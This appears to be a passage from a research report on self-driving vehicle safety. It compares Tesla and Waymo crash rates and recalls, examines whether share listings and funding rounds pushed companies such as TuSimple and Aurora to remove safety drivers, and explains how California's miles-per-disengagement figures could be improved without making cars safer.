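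By 26 November, Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas, but riders had spotted only 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). In early December, Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but this total may include miles driven with a safety monitor aboard (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

Tesla removed its monitors after much less robotaxi driving than Waymo had done at the same point. Its robotaxis had driven about 800,000 miles by mid-January. Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads, nearly all with safety drivers, before it opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020.

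Tesla could also learn from the far greater distances its customers drive with its driver-assistance software. Waymo doubts this is enough. In August its head of AI foundations, Srikanth Thirumalai, called upgrading a driver-assistance system to full autonomy a "false summit", according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*. Thirumalai argued that supervised miles cannot replace what a system learns with no human backup. If he is right, Tesla's method calls for caution, but every company also has a reason to take the employee out of the car sooner.

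### The million-robotaxi milestone

In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award for Musk that could be worth about $1 trillion. It has twelve parts, each worth roughly 1 percent of Tesla's shares. To earn each part, Musk must meet a target for the company's market value and an operating target. One of the operating targets is a million robotaxis in commercial operation, measured as a daily average over three consecutive months, according to the proxy statement Tesla sent shareholders before the vote. Customers' cars count if they carry passengers for Tesla's service.

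To reach the milestone, Tesla would need about 900 times as many cars as the Cybercabs that Texas had registered by late November. Building that many would take years, but Tesla has already sold millions of cars, and a software update could turn many of them into robotaxis. The milestone therefore rewards Musk for letting customers' cars drive passengers with nobody at the wheel. Tesla would have less control over the maintenance of those cars than of its own fleet, and none of the operating targets concerns crashes.

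The award is still weak evidence about Tesla's actions in 2026. It runs for ten years, so it sets no deadline for removing a monitor in a particular month. The first market-value target is $2 trillion, and a fatal robotaxi crash could prevent Tesla from reaching it. Musk had also promised driverless Teslas for years before the award existed.

### Fourteen crashes in 800,000 miles

By mid-January 2026 Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, compared them with an estimated 800,000 miles of driving:

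800,000 / 14 ≈ 57,000 miles per crash.

Fourteen crashes is a small sample, so luck could have changed the count substantially. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number is 7.65 to 23.5. Dividing the mileage by those limits gives roughly 34,000 to 105,000 miles per crash.

Gioino used two figures for human drivers. According to Tesla's safety report, an average American has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, or three or four in 800,000 miles. The other figure, attributed to NHTSA, is one crash every 500,000 miles, or 1.6 over the same distance. Even the top of Tesla's range for miles per crash is well below both figures, so bad luck alone cannot explain the gap.

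But the human figures aren't directly comparable. Tesla's 14 crashes include one in which a car backed into a pole or tree at 1 mile an hour, which few people would report to the police. The national average also includes freeways, where cars crash less often per mile than on city streets. And dividing the country's crashes by its total mileage counts a two-car crash once, even though two drivers crashed. Correcting for that alone would lower the 500,000 figure to about 300,000. On the other hand, a Tesla employee was in the car during these crashes and could have stopped the car, so the software might have done worse alone.

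The mileage is also uncertain. Tesla had reported about 700,000 paid miles through November, and the rest is an estimate. Paid miles may also leave out driving without a passenger. Hubbard found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are empty. If the same were true of Tesla's, its cars would have had one crash per 110,000 miles.

Comparing Tesla with Waymo avoids many of these problems, because both report crashes to NHTSA under the same rules. In mid-2026 Electrek counted 18 Tesla crashes since the Austin launch and about 697 Waymo crashes. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA, and reached 271 million by the end of June 2026, so it probably drove about 130 million miles in the period those reports cover. In 2023 Waymo had described 20 collisions and minor contacts in its first million driverless miles. The table compares Waymo's recent crash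 rate with that earlier rate and with Tesla's.

| Cars | Crashes | Miles | Miles per crash | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla with monitors, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 (estimate) | 57,000 | 34,000–105,000 |
| Tesla driverless, to September 2026 | 24 | Nearly 2 million | 83,000 | 56,000–130,000 |
| Waymo driverless, mid-2025 to spring 2026 | 697 | 130 million (estimate) | 190,000 | 170,000–200,000 |
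| Waymo's first million driverless miles | 20 | 1 million | 50,000 | 32,000–82,000 |

Tesla's driverless cars crash more than twice as often per mile as Waymo's do now, but no more often than Waymo's did when it started. Waymo's early count may include minor contacts that Tesla doesn't have to report today, so Tesla didn't necessarily start out safer. Still, most of the current gap may be what any new company would have, whether or not it was rushing.

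### Newer crash reports and Tesla's defence

The count of 24 driverless crashes comes from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla that used NHTSA data through September. Another 19 crashes happened with monitors aboard. The driverless crashes began in May, with three a month through July, nine in August and six in September.

Tesla's own mileage announcements suggest that its crashes have grown more slowly than its mileage, although Motorhead concludes the opposite. By 22 July its cars had driven 380,000 driverless miles and had six to nine crashes, depending on when in July the last three happened, or one per 42,000 to 63,000 miles. Over the next ten weeks they drove about 1.6 million miles and had 15 to 18 crashes, or one per 89,000 to 107,000 miles. The improvement could be luck, and only Tesla can verify the mileage.

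Most of the crashes also seem to have been minor or somebody else's fault. For months Tesla withheld its descriptions of them as confidential business information, which Gioino says no other company did. When it released 17 of them in the spring of 2026, Electrek found that most did not attribute the crash to Tesla's software. In many, another driver hit the back or side of the robotaxi. NHTSA's data list one recent crash as involving hospital treatment, but according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, the car hit a pothole at about 29 miles an hour and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care.

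*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) notes that the Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months. Some of them may be among the 24. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four happened during driverless operation at no more than about 5 miles an hour. The two that caused injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver aboard.

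Tesla's remote driving is harder to defend. In five of the 43 crashes, an employee was steering the robotaxi remotely, usually after it had stopped and could not continue on its own. Motorhead found no such crash among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, whose remote staff advise the software instead of driving. The Cybercab has no steering wheel, so Tesla may come to rely on remote drivers even more.

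In July, Tesla defended its record by saying that its cars had driven 380,000 driverless miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). NHTSA's data show at least six crashes by then, so the claim is true only if none of them was notable. Tesla's small fleet is better evidence of care. Musk had promised hundreds of cars and investors were waiting for them, but five months after the first driverless rides Tesla was running 14. It let its fleet goals slip instead of sending out more cars than its software could handle. Electrek explains the small fleet less flatteringly, saying that the technology was not ready and Musk was waiting for a rewrite. But even on that account, Tesla was waiting until its software was ready, as its critics would want.

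Tesla's behaviour is consistent with Koopman's remark that removing the safety driver is the most visible progress a company can show. Tesla removed monitors from a few cars within weeks of a public deadline, which let Musk say that the company had driverless robotaxis, and the number of people at risk stayed small. The deadline and the removal are both documented, but no email or testimony shows that the deadline caused the removal. One laggard and one leader also cannot establish a general rule, especially when Tesla and Waymo differ in their sensors and management too.

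### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo was driving about 2 million miles a week in October 2025 and more than 4 million by March 2026. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Knutsson, *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*). By February 2026 it was giving 400,000 rides a week and planned to enter 20 more cities that year (Grzelewski, 2026, *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*). Its recalls grew with the fleet, from 3,067 cars in December 2025 to 4,488 in November 2026.

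NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of the December recall. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. The problem began in September 2025, when a software update introduced a new method of predicting what other road users would do. The software then sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing it, and the car drove past while the bus's lights were flashing and its stop sign was out. Waymo noticed the problem on 22 September, decided on a fix on 30 October and finished installing it on 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

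The school district in Austin asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) cites the district's list of 19 incidents and asks whether Waymo had agreed. Waymo had not agreed, and when it announced the recall on 5 December, it said it would not suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). It thought the new software was good enough, and told reporters that the update had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, 2025).

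The update did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. The car sent remote staff a query about whether the bus had its signals on, an employee in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also records that five other vehicles, with human drivers, passed the same bus.

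In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the recall had worked. It said most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the fix (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that an inquiry is not a finding and that the total number of incidents is not public.

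More incidents after the fix does not necessarily mean more incidents per mile. In the nine weeks or so before Waymo completed the fix, its cars drove about 18 million miles with the faulty software. Over the next 17 weeks, to mid-March, they drove about 50 million. If the incidents NHTSA refers to end around then, the rate per mile fell unless nearly three quarters or more of them came after the fix, and "most" could mean 55 percent or 90 percent. But a recall is meant to remove a fault, and halving the rate would not have done that.

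Declining the district's request is the clearest case of Waymo refusing a safeguard that others had advised. Agreeing would have meant losing a few hours of service a day in one city. Waymo had some reason to trust its fix, but the fix had been in place for only about three weeks, and later incidents showed that the district was right to be cautious.

### Freeways and the San Francisco power cut

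The freeway faults took longer to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the dates. In April 2026 Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It updated the software in June and began returning to the freeways on 25 June, just over five weeks after the second restriction.

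By the autumn, Waymo's cars were making the same kind of mistake. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, days after another software update. The next day, a Waymo car drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

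Waymo stopped freeway trips everywhere else on 18 November, although California's order did not require it to, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. The next day it filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars, one over how the cars handle closed freeway lanes and one over how they handle junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Nobody was hurt in the 11 closed-lane incidents. A spokesperson called the recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" and said they would help as Waymo expanded into more complex environments (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

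Nobody outside Waymo can calculate a rate for these incidents, because Waymo does not publish its freeway mileage separately in its safety comparison. The count also overstates how many new situations the software failed to handle. All the cars run similar software, so seven of them can make the same mistake at one closure in a night. A larger fleet will bring more cars to each closure even if the software stays the same.

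A safeguard that works for a small fleet can fail as the fleet grows. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's remote staff could not keep up with the cars' requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights. Waymo said that its cars had got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It suspended the service during the outage, then began updating the software to give cars information about power cuts so that they would need less help. Reducing these checks was not necessarily a safety shortcut, because the checks had left cars blocking junctions.

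### Is Waymo less careful or only larger?

Waymo's crash record on city streets has not worsened. After 127 million miles, it reported 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and after 271 million miles, 82 percent fewer. The newer miles must therefore have been slightly safer than the older ones, with roughly 84 percent fewer injury crashes. If Waymo were spending less on the safety of its ordinary driving, its record would probably have worsened by now.

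These statistics exclude freeways and do not count a car that drives past a school bus without hitting anyone. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that CNN's investigation of Waymo also found that serious crashes may be rarer, but emergency crews have new problems to deal with.

Waymo's most questionable decisions were to keep its cars running at school times in Austin and to return to the freeways in June. In both cases it knew of a specific fault and relied on new software that did not fix it. It has also been willing to limit its service. According to NHTSA, when Waymo's cars drove into standing water on faster roads in the spring, the company tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy.

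The timing gives little support to the idea that Tesla prompted these decisions. Waymo opened the freeways and turned down the Austin school district before Tesla had carried any passengers without a monitor. When Waymo returned to the freeways in June, Tesla had about 14 driverless cars. Tesla came closest in October, when its robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's for one week. Waymo still drove seven times as many nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Three weeks later, Waymo gave up freeway trips across the country. A leader cutting safety to stay ahead would have kept those trips wherever regulators allowed them, although California's ban had already made the problem hard to ignore.

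Waymo has therefore changed mainly in size, and on city streets it is no less careful than before. But on freeways it expanded faster than it could fix a known fault. Its own growth plans explain this better than competition from Tesla does, since it was aiming for 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and had little more than half that many in November.

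## Do share listings and funding rounds act as deadlines?

Waymo set out much of its 2026 expansion plan while raising $16 billion from investors. Companies raising money have to say how they will use it and roughly when. A self-driving company with little revenue has few things to promise besides a driverless vehicle, and once investors expect one by a certain date, managers may remove the safety driver before the software is ready.

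### How a milestone becomes a deadline

Before a company sells shares to the public, it must publish a prospectus describing its business, plans and risks. TuSimple, a San Diego developer of self-driving trucks, filed one in early 2021. Its trucks then carried a safety driver and an engineer. It planned to go "driver out" that year and to start mass production with the truck maker Navistar in 2024, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving truck startup TuSimple files for public ownership*.

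TuSimple raised more than $1 billion on 15 April 2021 at a valuation of about $8.5 billion, as FleetOwner's *TuSimple’s Mullen maps out trucking’s self-driving future* (2021) reported. Its revenue for 2021 was $6.3 million. Investors were unlikely to pay about 1,350 times annual revenue for the existing business alone, so the share price depended almost entirely on trucks that could not yet drive themselves.

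Listed companies also take analysts' questions on a call every three months. On TuSimple's first such call, the analysts seemed "fixated" on the plan to remove the driver, according to FreightWaves' *Wall Street watching as TuSimple focuses on autonomous trucking’s holy grail*. Chief executive Cheng Lu told them, "It's not a PR stunt."

By this stage a delay is expensive. Suppose a company worth $4 billion needs to raise $400 million. It can issue new shares equal to 10 percent of the existing ones, but if it announces a delay and the share price halves, it has to issue 20 percent. Employees who hold shares lose money too. A public demonstration is especially hard to postpone because everyone can see whether it happened, while hardly anyone outside the company can see whether the engineers finished their tests.

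A private funding round creates less of this pressure, because a company can explain a delay to a few investors in a meeting. But it may need those investors again in two years, which is the pressure Koopman describes.

### TuSimple removes the driver

In November 2021, Lu still expected the first run without a driver before the end of the year, on an 80-mile route between the Phoenix and Tucson areas (Butcher (2021), in *TuSimple plans ‘driver-out’ public tests by year end*). TuSimple made the run on the night of 22 December, nine days before year end. One vehicle drove ahead to look for hazards, and another followed that could stop the truck. TuSimple had therefore removed one safeguard, the driver, but added an escort that no freight company could afford on ordinary deliveries.

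In February, TuSimple (2022) announced that it would continue driverless runs and aim for "commercial viability by the end of 2023". Lu said the runs proved that the system was "feature complete" and could safely handle "all the edge cases", according to FreightWaves' *TuSimple will make driverless testing permanent en route to commercialization*. A few escorted trips along one road were weak evidence for such a strong claim.

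On 6 April 2022, a TuSimple truck with a driver and an engineer aboard swerved left on a freeway near Tucson and hit a concrete barrier. The Wall Street Journal reported that August that the truck had executed a steering command about two and a half minutes old. TuSimple blamed human error, saying the crew had not restarted the system properly before switching it on. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon told the newspaper that the software should never have executed such an old command. Their argument is stronger, because a truck at 65 miles an hour travels 2.7 miles in that time.

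The Journal reported that more than a dozen former employees, along with outside analysts, were worried that TuSimple was taking risks on public roads in a rush to get to market. This is direct testimony about haste, but it does not show that the listing caused the crash. Engineers at a company with no deadline can also forget to check the age of a command. TuSimple also had plenty of money in December 2021, so it could have survived a delay of several months.

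The date of the driverless run suggests deadline pressure more strongly than the crash does. TuSimple had promised investors the run would happen that year, and it happened in the last ten days. If the company had waited until its engineers were satisfied, the run could have come in any month. The deadline probably affected when TuSimple took the driver out, but it may have made engineers work faster rather than test less.

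TuSimple missed its later milestones. Navistar ended the partnership in December 2022, and a year later TuSimple announced that it was winding down its American business.

### Aurora postpones its launch

Aurora, the company that bought Uber's self-driving unit, went public in November 2021 by merging with a listed shell company. It told investors that it would launch driverless trucks in late 2023. It later postponed the launch to 2024, and in October 2024 postponed it again to April 2025. Aurora announced the service, between Dallas and Houston, on 1 May 2025.

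Aurora had enough money to run about 16 months late because investors kept funding it. It raised about $820 million in 2023 and $480 million in 2024 by selling shares. Being publicly listed exposed Aurora to impatient shareholders, but it also gave the company a way to fund the delay.

Less than three weeks after the launch, Aurora moved an employee it called an "observer" from the back of the cab to the driver's seat. Trucking Dive reported that PACCAR, which made the trucks, had asked for this because they contained "certain prototype parts". Aurora said in *Updating our driverless operations* that its testing, which covered nearly 10,000 requirements, showed that the person was not needed. It had agreed to the request "after much consideration", so the two companies may have been discussing it for a while.

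Accounts of the observer's role differ. Aurora said the observer would not operate the truck and that the software would handle everything, including pulling over. But Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reported that the person could intervene if needed. These accounts may both be true, since someone in the driver's seat can reach the brake even if operating the truck isn't their job.

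The reversal was embarrassing for Aurora. It undid the most visible part of a launch that investors had awaited for years, and Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) noted that it came days after one of the company's founders left for General Motors. PACCAR, the supplier, would have shared the blame for a crash and had much less to gain from the milestone. A cautious supplier can evidently be a useful check on a company with impatient shareholders, but Aurora made the change only after it had launched.

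### Uber's listing and its self-driving unit

Uber filed its prospectus on 11 April 2019 and listed in May, a little over a year after the Tempe crash. Many of its investors were nervous about the self-driving unit's losses. They wanted Uber to spend less on it and had pressed Khosrowshahi to spin it off or find outside money (Dobush, 2019, *SoftBank and Toyota Looking to Invest $1 Billion in Uber Self-Driving Technology*).

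He raised the money a week after the filing. According to The Express Tribune, Toyota and the parts maker Denso put in $667 million and SoftBank's Vision Fund put in $333 million, in a deal that valued the unit at $7.25 billion. Uber had spent $457 million in 2018 on research into self-driving cars, flying cars and other technology, so the $1 billion would have paid for about two more years at that rate.

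Uber's prospectus did not promise an early launch. Uber warned that even after robotaxis arrived, it would still need human drivers for heavy traffic, complex routes and unusual weather (Axios, *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks*, 2019). It also conceded that competitors such as Waymo, Cruise and Tesla might have better technology (9to5Mac). The nearest milestone came from the Toyota deal, under which self-driving minivans would join pilot programmes from 2021 (Digital Trends). In December 2020, before the pilots were due, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit.

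Uber kept its new safeguards through the listing. According to VentureBeat's *Uber's 250 autonomous cars have driven millions of miles*, the cars still carried two employees, who swapped places every two hours, and did not drive at night or in bad weather. The approaching listing may well have prompted the demand that Meyhofer's managers had heard in September 2018, to show something "very publicly by 2019", since Khosrowshahi had already said that Uber would go public that year. But there is no sign that this pressure led Uber to weaken a safeguard, and another fatal crash just before the share sale would have harmed the company far more than a year of testing without visible progress.

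### Pony.ai and WeRide list twice

WeRide listed in New York in October 2024 and Pony.ai a month later. Both then listed in Hong Kong on 6 November 2025. Pony.ai's main milestone for 2025 was a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis by the end of the year, which it met. WeRide had a longer-term goal of tens of thousands of robotaxis by 2030.

WeRide removed safety staff close to a listing. On 31 October 2025, six days before its shares began trading in Hong Kong, it received a permit in Abu Dhabi for commercial rides with no employee in the car, and it opened the service with Uber later in November. The news was well timed for selling shares, but WeRide had been testing cars without staff there for months, and Abu Dhabi's authorities decided when to issue the permit. Both companies announce permits, new cities and larger fleets so often that some good news was bound to come out in the week of a listing.

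A fleet target also puts less direct pressure on safety than a promise to remove the driver. Pony.ai could reach 1,000 cars by buying them, whether or not they were ready to run without staff. The pressure comes later, when shareholders ask how much the cars earn.

### Waymo raises money without listing

Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in its February 2026 funding round, up from analysts' estimates of about $30 billion five years earlier. Waymo said the money would let it move with "unprecedented velocity" while keeping its safety standards (Liedtke's *Google raises another $16 billion for self-driving taxi unit Waymo* (2026)). Days later, its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said Waymo would pass 1 million paid rides a week by the end of the year (Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026)).

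In mid-November Waymo was giving "over half a million" rides a week, according to FutureSearch's forecasting page *Alphabet reports Waymo as separate segment by 2027*. It had 4,488 cars then, which works out to about 16 rides per car per day. To reach a million rides a week in the six weeks left, Waymo needed either twice as many cars or about 32 rides a day from each.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. That made the target harder to reach, because long trips take more time without freeways and each car completes fewer of them.

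Waymo's choice of investors may have made this easier. Alphabet was reportedly going to provide $13 billion of the $16 billion (Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand*, 2026), so the outside investors had little power to insist on a date. Mawakana said in Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Tekedra Mawakana, Co-CEO of Waymo* that the company wanted backers who could see "the very long vision". She has also said that resisting pressure to scale quickly takes "a tremendous amount of discipline" (The Stanford Daily's *Waymo co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana outlines vision for a world of autonomous vehicles*), which suggests that the company does face such pressure.

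Debt may make Waymo less patient. *Complement our equity financing with debt* (Dina, 2026) reports that Waymo closed its first loan in October, borrowing $5 billion at 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate. That margin alone costs about $260 million a year. Shareholders can wait for a return, but Waymo must pay interest on schedule even if its cars aren't allowed on freeways.

Waymo has not announced a plan to list. In early December it was in early talks to let employees sell roughly $500 million of shares at a valuation of about $140 billion (Eastmoney's *Waymo洽谈员工股份出售计划 交易估值或达1400亿美元* (2026)). Ammann had argued for listing Cruise partly because engineers needed shares they could sell, and an employee sale would weaken that reason for Waymo to go public.

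### Disclosure as a restraint

A listing can also make a company more careful about what it claims. Under American law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over an important falsehood in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The law protects many honest forecasts by listed companies that carry proper warnings, but not forecasts in an initial public offering. Companies that went public by merging with a shell, as Aurora did, generally assumed that they had this protection, so they were freer to publish distant targets. The US Securities and Exchange Commission ruled out the protection for such mergers in 2024.

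TuSimple's shareholders sued after the Journal's report, accusing the company of overstating the safety of its technology and hiding its dealings with a related Chinese business, and TuSimple agreed to pay $189 million. Cruise paid the woman its car dragged between $8 million and $12 million. The cases are very different, but they suggest that a company may risk more by misleading its shareholders about safety than by injuring a pedestrian.

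But this liability covers false statements, and a company can describe a danger accurately in its prospectus and then expose people to it. Lu also made his claim about edge cases despite the threat of a lawsuit. Disclosure is most useful to outsiders who want to judge how much pressure a company is under. Pony.ai has to publish its losses, while Alphabet combines Waymo's with those of several other businesses.

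### Deadline or coincidence

| Company | Money raised | Milestone | Result | Safeguards near the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Investment in its unit, April 2019; listing, May 2019 | Toyota pilots from 2021 | Sold the unit first | Kept two employees in each car |
| TuSimple | Listing, April 2021 | Run without a driver in 2021 | Met on 22 December | Removed the driver, added escort vehicles |
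| Aurora | Listing, November 2021 | Driverless trucks in late 2023 | Launched in spring 2025 | Put an observer back in the driver's seat |
| Pony.ai | Listings, November 2024 and November 2025 | 1,000 robotaxis by the end of 2025 | Met | No reported change |
| WeRide | Listings, October 2024 and November 2025 | Tens of thousands of robotaxis by 2030 | Not yet due | Removed staff in Abu Dhabi with a permit |
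| Waymo | Funding round, February 2026 | 1 million paid rides a week by the end of 2026 | About half that in mid-November | Stopped freeway rides |

TuSimple is the only company where a date given to investors probably influenced a safety decision. Even there, the evidence is the timing and the recollections of former employees, and no document connects the date to the decision. The timing of WeRide's change in Abu Dhabi looks like a coincidence. Uber and Waymo kept or added safeguards when they had good reason to impress investors.

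Aurora is the most useful comparison for TuSimple because both companies developed self-driving trucks, went public in 2021 and promised shareholders a driverless truck by a set date. TuSimple met its date, while Aurora missed its own by more than a year and still raised money. This suggests that a listing leaves managers more freedom to delay than they may think.

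## Did mileage and disengagement counts reward the wrong behaviour?

For years, the only standardised American measure outsiders could use to compare self-driving systems was the number of miles a company's test cars drove in California per disengagement. The state published the figures every year, and journalists ranked companies by them. But a company could move up the rankings without making its cars any safer.

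### What California asked companies to count

California's legislature allowed testing of self-driving cars with a driver aboard in 2012, and the DMV issued its testing rules in 2014, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Each company had to report by 1 January on the 12 months ending in November.

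The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off the self-driving mode because the technology had failed, or because safe operation required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". For each disengagement, companies reported the type of road, who initiated it and a plain account of the cause. They also reported each car's monthly mileage. They could leave out test tracks, simulation and driving in other states.

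The definition left much to the company's judgment, because a safety driver who takes over never finds out whether the car would have handled the situation safely. According to Harris, in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, Waymo's drivers took over many thousands of times a year. Waymo then simulated what the car would have done without them, and reported only the cases in which it would have done something unsafe. For 2016, it reported 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles. Bosch reported more than 1,400 in 983 miles, a rate over 7,000 times as high, but Harris warned that every company counted differently.

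Large gaps between companies did provide some information. Even if Waymo's drivers took over 5,000 times in 2016, its cars drove about 127 miles per takeover, compared with about 0.7 for Bosch. But Bosch may have been testing a single component on a difficult road.

### The league table

| Company | Miles per disengagement, 2018 | Miles per disengagement, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 205 | 18,050 |
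| Waymo | 11,017 | 13,219 |
| Cruise | 5,205 | 12,221 |
| Apple | 1.1 | 118 |
| Aurora | 87 | 94 |
| Uber | 0.4 | — |

California DMV (2020) said the reports "are not intended to compare one company with another". Journalists used them that way anyway. Axios' *By the numbers* (2019) called the figures a poor way to compare companies, then named Waymo "by far the leader" and put Apple last. The Robot Report called Apple's performance "amateurish" and suggested it might explain why Apple had reportedly laid off more than 200 people from the project.

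Baidu ranked first for 2019. Its four cars drove 108,300 miles with six disengagements, according to TechNode's *Disengagements and the race for self driving supremacy* (2020). Six is a very small number to base a ranking on. If disengagements are treated as independent events, the 95 percent range for Baidu's true miles per disengagement runs from about 8,300 to 49,000, which includes the results of both Waymo and Cruise. Baidu could have come first by luck even if all three companies had counted disengagements in the same way.

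Waymo and Cruise each promoted their disengagement rates at one time and criticised the measure at another. In February 2019, Waymo (2019) announced that its rate had halved, which it said "shows that our cars are getting better" at handling varied situations. A year later, when Baidu ranked ahead of it on the measure, Waymo said disengagement rates did "not provide relevant insights" into what its system could do, as Claims Journal (2020) reported. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief technology officer, wrote in January 2020 that it was a "myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. In early 2021, Cruise was advertising 28,520 miles per "reportable disengagement", according to The Robot Report. Jim McPherson, a transportation lawyer, told Claims Journal that some of the industry's objections were valid and others "disingenuous", since companies could have explained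 their disengagements more fully.

It is harder to show that investors relied on the ranking. Tesla reported only one 12-mile drive for 2019, with no disengagements, while its share price rose on optimism about its technology. Aurora stayed near the bottom of the ranking and still bought Uber's self-driving unit and went public. A good ranking was useful publicity, but both companies raised plenty of money without one.

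### Why the ratio misleads

Suppose a company testing in a suburb has 10 disengagements in 100,000 miles, and a company testing in a dense city has 10 in 10,000 miles. The suburban company can advertise 10,000 miles per disengagement and the city company only 1,000.

Suppose a suburban car meets something difficult, such as a cyclist swerving round a van, once every 10 miles, while a city car meets five such situations every mile. The suburban system has failed in 10 of 10,000 difficult situations, or one in 1,000. The city system has failed in 10 of 50,000, or one in 5,000. The city system is five times as reliable in the situations that matter, yet it ranks far below the suburban one.

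Something similar seems to have happened at Aurora. In *Aurora's 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report*, Urmson (2020) wrote that in a typical mile the company's cars met about three times as many vehicles as the year before, and nearly ten times as many pedestrians. Aurora's rate hardly changed, from 11.5 disengagements per 1,000 miles to 10.6, but its disengagements per pedestrian encountered fell roughly elevenfold. Urmson ran Aurora and had good reason to look for a flattering explanation for a low ranking, but the arithmetic is sound if his traffic figures are right.

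Differences in location also make the small gap between Waymo and Cruise hard to interpret. Cruise did all its Californian testing in San Francisco, while Waymo also tested in suburbs such as Mountain View. Judging by these figures, Cruise might have had the better system in 2019, and they contained no sign of the trouble it would have four years later.

### Improving the number without improving the car

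The easiest way to raise miles per disengagement is to move the test cars to easier roads. Suppose a system averages 1,000 miles per disengagement in the city and 10,000 in the suburbs. If it drives half its miles in each, its overall figure is about 1,800. If the company moves 90 percent of the driving to the suburbs, the figure rises to about 5,300 with the same software. In Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Vogt accused companies of doing this, saying they "carefully curate demo routes" and avoid areas with cyclists and pedestrians to keep disengagements down. He named no companies, and he was defending Cruise, which tested on hard streets. A company could also do its most difficult testing in Arizona, which did not require any reports.

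From July 2018 Apple reported only "important disengagements", those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, published the result, which was 28 in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. The new definition was arguably closer to the state's rule than the old one, and Waymo had been filtering its takeovers for years. But a reader who saw only this ratio and the one from the spring would have wrongly concluded that Apple's cars had become some 1,800 times better.

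Cruise's improvement in 2019 is more ambiguous, because nobody outside the company could tell how much of it came from better software. According to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*, Cruise reported 43 disengagements in the first half of the year, or one per 7,635 miles, and attributed the later improvement to upgrades and revamped testing procedures. Its annual totals imply about 25 disengagements in the second half, or one per 20,000 miles.

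The most dangerous way to increase miles per disengagement is for safety drivers to wait longer before they take over. Urmson told Claims Journal that judging a company by its disengagement rate creates an "odd incentive" because it puts pressure on the person in the car. That pressure grows as the system gets better, because each disengagement has a larger effect on the figure. One fewer disengagement would have raised Baidu's 2019 figure by 20 percent, to 21,660 miles, but would have barely changed Bosch's 2016 figure.

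### Uber's "perverse incentives"

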